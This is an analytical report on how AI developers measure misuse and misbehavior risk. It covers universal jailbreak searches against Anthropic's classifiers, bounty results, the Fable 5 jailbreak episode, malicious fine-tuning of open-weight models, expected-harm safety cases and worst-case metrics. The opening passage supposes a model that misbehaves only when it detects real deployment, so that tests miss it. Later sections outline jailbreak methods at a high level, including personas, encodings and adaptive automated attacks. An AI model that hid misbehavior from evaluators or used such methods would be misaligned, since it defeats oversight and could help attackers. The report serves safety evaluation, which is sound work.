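Monitoring found these cases because the model made too little effort to hide them. A more capable model might misbehave rarely on purpose, and what a forecast could reveal would then depend on how the model chose when to misbehave. Suppose it misbehaved at random on one request in 100,000, so that p(x) was 0.001% for every request. An evaluator who could measure such small probabilities would see the problem in a test of any size, and would correctly forecast about ten failures in a million requests.

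If the model instead misbehaved only when it saw evidence of real use, such as a customer's live database, p(x) would be zero for every request in an artificial test, and there would be no line to extend. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, and then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident. This test would require reliable estimates of extremely small probabilities for long sequences of actions, but these methods can so far handle only single tokens.

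## Catastrophic misuse: searching for one attack that works

A person who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack chooses what to ask, whereas deployment forecasts treat requests as random. Evaluators of these dangers therefore put little weight on a model's average behavior across requests. They recruit people to search for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain, and report whether anyone found one and how long it took.

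### Why one method for every question matters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains this choice by what a non-expert would need from a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. They must also be detailed and cover nearly every step where the person needs guidance. A universal jailbreak provides all of this by, in effect, removing the model's safeguards.

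An average success rate can't show whether any single jailbreak method works on every question an attacker needs answered. Suppose a weapon requires ten answers, and half of all jailbreak attempts succeed against each of two models. Against the first model, every method has an independent 50% chance on each question, so a randomly chosen method has about a 0.1% chance of yielding all ten answers. Against the second, half of the methods work on every question and the rest work on none, so the chance is 50%.

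Sharma and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that partial jailbreaks are much less useful. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is then 0.6% for a 10-step process and 0.004% for a 20-step process. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard.

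Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. An attacker can combine several such methods. Sharma and colleagues partly allowed for this by pooling each participant's successes. The best participant got the model to answer six of the ten questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

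But attackers can also share what they find. When an answer needed only half the unguarded model's detail to pass, four reports contained a passing answer to even the hardest question, so the participants together had passing answers to all ten. Many of those answers probably scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

### A 4.4% success rate and one universal jailbreak

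Constitutional Classifiers are AI systems that check user requests and model answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent two months trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six.

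That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so the result came from a system Anthropic could not have deployed. Improved classifiers added only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic tested the improved version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, reports a success rate of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks.

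In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

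The low average success rate therefore suggested that the defense was secure, even though a universal jailbreak existed. Adding the winning method to the automated test once for each of its ten questions would have raised the success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The length of the search also mattered, because the challenge would have found no universal jailbreak if it had ended on the fifth day.

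Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

### The 2026 classifiers

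Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a stronger system that uses less compute. A simple probe monitors the guarded model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. In a month of testing on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

The researchers paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs, using eight target questions each time. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the system to answer at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

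| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Checks answers together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but it also had the fewest attempts. If the first and final versions had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance that the final version had at most one of their combined 14 high-risk jailbreaks. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

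Testers can fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists, as happened with the two-stage version. In 569,000 attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The number of universal jailbreaks found also depends on the definition. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. This one arguably meets that definition, but they report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, since this one did not get answers to all eight questions.

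Getting past the safeguards doesn't guarantee good answers either. Two jailbreaks of the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Since the drops differed so much, an attacker who kept looking might find a jailbreak that lowers the score less.

### Fable 5: one jailbreak and a 99% repair

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Its average results looked excellent. SC Media reported that the safeguards had blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where no one tried to evade them. An outside tester sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and found that it complied with none of them.

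The searches for a universal jailbreak were slightly less reassuring. Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had found none in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

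Claims of success came within days of the launch. An AI hacker announced a jailbreak, but Anthropic denied that it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon also reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

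Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases." It said that the remaining answers would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

The government had acted after a single jailbreak, but Anthropic reported the fix as a rate. As with models A and B, the remaining 1% could be a small chance of success on every attempt or a few wordings that always work, and a persistent attacker could exploit either. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it is weak evidence about modified versions or other methods. Anthropic claims that the answers that get through are not very useful, which would limit the danger, but the 99% figure does not measure usefulness.

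*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that a high average can be misleading here. It describes four kinds of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than the aggregate figures implied.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

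Anthropic argued that the Amazon jailbreak had done little to increase the danger. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. But the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft from Anthropic scores four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
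- Breadth is the number of different targets or attack types for which the same method works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

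A jailbreak's severity can change over time, so a severity rating should include its date. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Discoverability changes too, since a method known only to a trusted researcher becomes more dangerous once someone posts it online.

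By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak's capability gain was close to zero, and its level under the framework would probably have been 0. The government may have disagreed, or it may have worried about what else the method could unlock. With the framework, both sides would at least have had specific claims to check, such as whether weaker models could do the same work.

A jailbreak's success rate affects the level only indirectly, because a method that needs many retries scores lower on ease of weaponization. A method that works once in 100 attempts could still rate as severe if it gave attackers a large new capability. Adding up the scores could produce a low total for a narrow jailbreak that revealed one devastating vulnerability. Reviewers would have to notice the low total and raise it, and Anthropic lists this case as a reason for doing so.

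### What "none found" supports

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next model, Fable 5.1. Two outside teams had tested its protection against hacking. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The other team, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and could not get any output that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

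If the prompts 10a Labs ran were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.045% on the average success rate of prompts like them. It doesn't limit how often the best prompt someone else could write would succeed.

The search by Trajectory Labs is easier to assess in hours than in requests. Suppose discoveries occur at a constant average rate. The only universal jailbreak found for the second design in the table took 100 hours. If that is the average time needed to find one, a 74-hour search will miss it 48% of the time. If the average is 1,000 hours, the search will miss it 93% of the time, but at that rate 10,000 people who each tried for an hour after release would find about ten. The result is decent evidence against a jailbreak that skilled people can find in a day or two, but weak evidence against anything harder.

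The bug bounty for Fable 5 was a stronger test by this measure. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average discovery time below about 330 hours. But this applies only to people like the participants. The UK institute's progress in a brief test suggests that its experts got much more done per hour than the bounty participants did on average.

A finding of zero can also leave out partial successes. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them all and concluded that one was permitted use and that in the other ten sessions, Fable 5.1 had given only help that the policy allows, without seeing the overall goal. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

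Trajectory Labs therefore got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but got four by using it with another model. Anthropic expects less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. A tester could check this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human effort. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have given an attacker useful help even though no safeguard had failed.

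The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The institute also reports how long its experts need, which is more informative than whether they succeed. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert time. For a model released six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

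If each figure comes from one search and discoveries occur at a constant rate, two equally strong systems would show a gap this large by chance only about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the same data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. A seven-hour search is also not much of an obstacle to someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

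OpenAI's safeguards have a similar structure to Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast filter that picks out conversations about dangerous subjects such as biology and passes them to a more careful classifier. OpenAI also tests its models with its automated attacker, GPT-Red.

### Testing what the model could do without safeguards

Evaluators can also estimate how much harm a successful jailbreak would make possible by removing the safeguards and measuring what the model can do. Developers often test a "helpful-only" variant, trained to answer every request. If this variant can't help with a dangerous task, a jailbroken version of the released model probably can't either.

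Anthropic tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards off. In one test, the model had to exploit known flaws in a part of Firefox running without some of the browser's usual defenses. It produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The case for releasing Fable 5.1 therefore depends on its safeguards, not on a lack of ability.

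These capability tests are also searches, so they can miss abilities. In another hacking test, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 milestones when it worked without interruption. The average rose to 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying after it stopped early. A determined attacker might find better ways to use the model than either of these two setups.

Removing refusals is not enough to estimate the worst case for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can train such a model further on dangerous tasks, so the adversarial worst case has to include changes to the model as well as to the request:

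open-weight worst case = max p_w(x), over all inputs x and all modified weights w that the attacker can reach.

The attacker also avoids the developer's other protections. They can delete the classifiers, make unlimited attempts without risking a ban, and keep using an old copy after the developer has fixed a weakness. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone three days after its release, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

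Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes their method, malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking puzzles.

The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what attackers could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

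This was a much better test than measuring how often the released model refused, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. It still gives only a lower bound on the worst case. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, but it tried only some of the possible training methods. People can also apply newer methods to the same weights.

### From hours of work to expected harm

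If an evaluator knows that a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, a developer still has to decide whether that is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert such times into expected yearly harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

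The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid attackers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each attacker fulfills over time. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this to the time the attackers spent.

The second part of the calculation concerns the people who might attempt the harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average harm from a successful attempt, and s(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Then

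expected yearly harm = a × D × the average of s(t) over the times that people are willing to spend.

Safeguards affect s(t) by slowing people down. Suppose someone needs answers to r requests and could make Q requests a day with an unguarded model, and let E(r) be the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all r. Then

s_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = s_unguarded(r/Q).

Attackers make the same progress as before, but later, and some will give up first. The developer subtracts the harm expected without any AI assistant, which leaves the harm the assistant adds.

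In an imaginary case, attackers make eight attempts a year. Four last three months and four last six, and each success kills 1,000 people. The chance of success rises with the square of the time spent, and evading the safeguards doubles the time needed for any amount of progress.

| | No AI assistant | Assistant with safeguards | Assistant without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after three months | 0.25% | 0.625% | 2.5% |
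| Chance of success after six months | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 | 125 | 500 |

The assistant adds 75 expected deaths a year with safeguards and 450 without. The developer would release it only if the estimate with safeguards was below the highest level of risk it had decided to accept, and would keep testing afterward.

### A one-time cost or a cost for every request

The result depends heavily on whether attackers have to defeat the safeguards repeatedly. Suppose they instead need two weeks to find a universal jailbreak, which then works on every request. An attacker who spends six months in total still has five and a half to work on the weapon, and expected deaths rise from 125 to about 410. If someone posts the jailbreak online, attackers no longer need the two weeks, and expected deaths rise to 500.

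Doubling the time to the first jailbreak therefore helps less than quickly disabling each jailbreak once attackers begin to use it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does this by retraining its models on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. A test that reports only the hours to the first success doesn't show how much these measures help.

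### Testing the other assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same. If a capable assistant encouraged twice as many people to try, expected deaths with safeguards would rise from 125 to 250, and the assistant would add 200 deaths instead of 75.

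They also assume that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes doesn't depend on this assumption, because it is the sum of each attempt's chance of success. But a shared jailbreak raises all of those chances together. Continued testing is meant to catch such jailbreaks, since the paid attackers can search the internet for them just as a novice would.

The argument covers only novices with less than $30,000, and it requires that the assistant add no serious risk in any other way. The strongest models may no longer meet that condition. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers could hire experts to look for jailbreaks and might keep trying for years, so a developer would need a separate estimate for them.

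The developer also needs time to react. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a promise to respond within one month was enough. The developer had this much time because misuse attempts were slow. If attackers in the imaginary case could act on a new jailbreak immediately, a month without effective safeguards would add about 31 expected deaths. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats and harms that need only a few requests as open problems.

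Fable 5 returned 19 days after Anthropic suspended it, which suggests that a month is feasible. But it was the suspension that removed the risk during those 19 days, and a developer would have to be willing to cut off all its users again for the next serious jailbreak.

The numbers that experts have to guess may be the largest source of uncertainty. Nobody has good data on how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, how long they will persist or how many people they would kill. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If the experts' estimates of a and D each span a factor of ten, the expected harm spans a factor of 100.

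The values of a and D cancel out when a developer compares safeguards. In the imaginary case, the safeguards remove five-sixths of the deaths that the assistant would add, whatever those values are. The model is therefore more useful for deciding which safeguard to build than for showing that the remaining risk is below a fixed limit, as the safety case must.

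## Choosing a target for a given risk

A developer choosing a target can start by considering six things about a failure and its circumstances: how much harm it does, whether the harm can be undone, whether harm adds up across failures or comes mostly from the first, whether someone is searching for failures, how often they can retry, and whether the developer will notice and correct the problem. The five behaviors below differ on most of these.

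| Behavior | Harm from one failure | Is someone searching? | Useful retries | Noticed and corrected? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Small, adds up | Rarely | Few | Readers see it at once | Expected rate on real traffic |
| Over-refusal | Small, adds up | No | A few rewordings | Users notice, but may not report it | Expected rate for each subject and language |
| Harmful answers, such as help with fraud | Moderate, and one answer may be enough | Sometimes | Dozens to thousands | Partly, through monitoring and bans | ASR@k, with k set by what one person can send before a ban |
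| Agent hijacking | Large, often irreversible | Yes | One per victim, or many against one company | Often too late | Against an attacker who adapts: attempt-level rate for mass attacks, scenario-level rate for targeted ones |
| Help with weapons | Catastrophic and irreversible | Yes, perhaps for months | As many as bans allow | A later fix can't undo the harm | Time and money a stated attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, and how long it keeps working |

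### Losses that add up

Suppose a model answers N requests and every failure costs h. Then

expected loss = h × [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)].

If the requests come from D, this is h × N × the expected rate. The result doesn't depend on how the failures are spread across requests or whether they are independent. When failures differ in severity, the developer calculates the loss for each kind and adds up the losses.

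Few safety benchmarks provide the numbers needed to choose a target. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

The mix of requests matters as much as severity. Suppose one model fails on 10% of fraud requests and no violent ones, while another does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both fail 5% of the time. If real users ask about fraud ten times as often as violence, the first model will fail ten times as often in use. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with data on how common each kind of request is. They found that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk.

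### When the first failure does the damage

If an agent leaks a company's master password, a second leak of the same password adds little. With a one-time harm H and independent answers,

expected harm = H × aggregate risk,

where aggregate risk is again the chance that at least one of the N answers fails. Halving a failure rate may hardly change that chance. If a developer cuts the expected number of failures from ten to five, losses that add up fall by half, but the chance of at least one failure only falls from nearly 100% to about 99%.

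The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the expected number of failures, so a low enough expected rate is sufficient here too. But proving that the rate is low enough is difficult. To keep the chance below 1% over N requests, the developer needs an expected failure rate below 0.01/N per request. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 × N test answers with no failures, or 300 million for a service with a million expected requests. Developers therefore have to rely on forecasts, or on a second safeguard that stops a failure from doing damage.

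Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes such safeguards in its definition of risk. As Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarizes it, each part of the risk from misaligned models is

probability that the problem occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

He accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The last term is easy to underestimate. Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz also points out that during one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company found out only in a later review. Christiano's low-stakes argument depends on developers seeing errors soon enough to retrain, so a developer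 who relies on it needs evidence that its monitoring works.

### When inputs respond to the model

An attacker chooses each input after seeing how the model handled earlier ones. If the developer repairs the ten requests on which model B always fails, the attacker looks for an eleventh. The distribution of attacks therefore depends on the model, and no fixed D can represent it. The target has to be a maximum over strategies:

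adversarial target = max over a in S of the chance that strategy a succeeds at least once in k attempts.

S is the set of strategies the attacker can carry out, where a strategy is a rule for choosing the next input based on everything seen so far. The number is meaningless unless the evaluator specifies S.

S also grows over time. Anthropic reports that US and UK government testers found universal jailbreaks by hiding harmful text in ways tailored to its defenses. The testers also built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one by improving it step by step. A good result can become outdated quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in February 2026, a month after Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that repeatedly queries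 a model and adapts to the results.

A developer can combine an adversarial target with an average one by minimizing over-refusal while keeping the attacker's success below a limit. Anthropic partly did this when it gave its hacking classifiers a wide safety margin.

### Quantiles and the worst few percent

A developer can choose a target between the average and the maximum that measures how the model does on the requests it handles worst, without making the result depend on a single request.

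The simplest option is a high quantile of p(x), such as the 95th percentile. This is the lowest value that p(x) exceeds on at most 5% of requests. It doesn't depend on how far p(x) exceeds that value on those requests.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of p(x) over the worst requests. For the worst share ρ,

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(p(x) − t, 0)] / ρ }.

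The best t is the quantile, so CVaR is the quantile plus the average amount by which the worst requests exceed it. For model B and the worst 5%, t is 0 and CVaR is 0.01/0.05, or 20%.

A third option is to set a tolerance and count the requests whose p(x) exceeds it, as Jones and colleagues do with their behavior frequency.

| Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate | 1% | 1% |
| 95th percentile of p(x) | 1% | 0% |
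| 99.5th percentile of p(x) | 1% | 100% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Requests with p(x) above 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
| Requests with p(x) above 2% | 0% | 1% |

B's quantile jumps from 0% to 100% as the level passes 99%, so a developer could make B look perfect or terrible by moving the level slightly. CVaR changes gradually with the level and stays above 0% because of the ten bad requests. It is at most the expected rate divided by ρ, and B reaches that limit.

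CVaR would suit over-refusal. If a model always refuses a nurse's questions about overdoses, the average barely changes, but requests like hers would dominate the worst 5%, even if nobody had thought to report overdose questions separately.

Measuring the failure rate on a model's worst 50 requests takes repeated answers to each request. With one answer to each of the 1,000 requests, model A fails on about ten, so its "worst" 50 include all ten failures and have a measured failure rate of 20%, the same as B's. Even with 100 answers each, A's measured rate would be about 3.5% instead of 1%, because the evaluator selects requests on which A failed more often by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the answers to each request to choose the worst requests and the other half to measure the failure rate on them.

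### Robust to most changes, but not to all

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applied the tolerance idea to image classifiers. The researchers make random changes to an image, within a small limit, and count a failure only if the classifier gets more than a share ρ of the altered versions wrong. An adversarial test would count a failure if the classifier got even one altered version wrong.

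They argue that training against the worst case is too conservative because a few rare changes cause most of the loss in ordinary accuracy. In a simple model with two overlapping groups of data points, they prove that the loss in accuracy from tolerating almost no errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, while the loss from tolerating none does not shrink. In many dimensions, nearly all random changes point in directions that hardly affect the classifier's decision, but an attacker can choose the one direction that does.

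Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, show how much depends on who makes the changes:

| Training method | Correct on unaltered photos | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistic method is the best of the three against random changes and the worst against an attacker. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a random change is a question that a user happens to phrase unusually. A developer worried about such questions could reasonably require good behavior on 99% of rewordings. That would offer almost no protection against someone who searches for a rewording in the remaining 1% and posts it online.

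### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

Researchers disagree about whether worst-case targets are achievable and whether they direct attention to the right risks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

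- The model's distribution over text is a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊. The weight α may be tiny but is above zero.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already written, its next sentence differs from what P₊ would write by more than β on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities).
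- P₋ stays bad. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average behavior score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.

Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and the number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

The prompt consists of text that is likely under P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the text comes from P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, nine sentences are enough. Cutting α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, raises the number needed by less than four. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one raises it by (log n)/β, or about three and a half for n = 1,000.

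Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B. They couldn't extract P₋ from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to misbehave after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed the misbehavior by about one sentence.

Not every behavior with a nonzero probability can be brought out by some prompt, though the theorem is often summarized that way. Model A fails on 1% of its answers whatever the request. Its failures are independent accidents, so it has no persistent bad part for a prompt to strengthen. The theorem describes something more like a persona that stays in character once the text has established it. Wolf and colleagues give evidence that language models contain such parts, but they leave to future work the question of how well the mixture describes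 real models.

The theorem also limits the length of the prompt, but not the time it takes to find one. It applies to a model with fixed weights whose users can write long enough prompts, and doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or a provider that bans the user. For a model that fits these assumptions, a suitable prompt will always exist, so making bad behavior ever rarer can't be relied on to bring the worst case to zero. A realistic adversarial target for such a model has to concern how hard it is to find and use a prompt that works.

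### Are the tests about the wrong attacks?

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, object that safety tests give too much weight to attacks that hardly anyone could carry out. They define

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries out the harm, given the model's answer.

They assume that this chance falls as the answer becomes harder to act on, given the money, skill and equipment required and any legal obstacles. They had a language model rate this difficulty for harmful requests from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and people checked a sample. Unsafe requests in two large collections of real chats averaged 1.35 and 1.13. Four common benchmarks had averages from 1.5 to 2.1, and their ratings overall were 1.47 times as high as those of the real requests.

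Chen and colleagues also found that models refuse harms that are expensive to carry out more reliably than cheap ones. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave harmful answers to 34% of the lowest-cost requests and none of the highest-cost ones. They argue that if cheap harms are more likely to happen, a well-calibrated model would refuse those more reliably.

These figures are a good reason to test more of what people actually ask, especially for behaviors whose harm adds up across many conversations. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes. Few people plan biological attacks, so chat logs contain few of their requests, but one such person could cause more harm than everyone else in the logs combined.

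The relative importance of common and rare harms also depends on the severity scale. Suppose a common harm has severity 2 and a 50% chance of happening, and a rare one has severity 5 and a 1% chance. Multiplying severity by probability makes the common harm 20 times as important. If each step on the scale instead means ten times as much damage, the rare harm is 20 times as important. Chen and colleagues' scale runs from low to catastrophic harm, and treating its scores as proportional to damage would make catastrophic harm only five times as bad as low harm, which is far too little.

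### The case for strong attackers

People who test models against determined attackers reply that such attacks are often neither costly nor difficult. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the safety group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 mostly public components, such as personas and text encodings. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, which included biology and hacking.

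Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal, and finding one cost about $58 on average. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were universal, at an average cost of about $278 each. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither set contained a universal combination against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues point out that a terrorist can try another model if one refuses, so a low average across the industry would offer little reassurance.

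The results also count against pessimism about worst-case targets. A developer can't rule out every jailbreak, but some developers have made these common jailbreaks fail while others have not. Timm and colleagues therefore propose resistance to them as a minimum standard, but stress that meeting it does not make a model secure. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are more expensive but can work better on the strongest models.

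Their zeros also depend on the judge's accuracy. In a sample that people checked, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. If those rates applied to every combination, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The judge must have missed fewer successes against Grok 4.5, because so many combinations passed there. But it missed 33% of successes in biology, so a zero there is less reassuring.

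A low success rate can also mislead when failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At 50 cents an attempt, an attack that works 1% of the time costs $50 per success. Counting attempts alone can hide large differences in this cost. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures how much computation an attack needs, and reports that this amount varies up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model.

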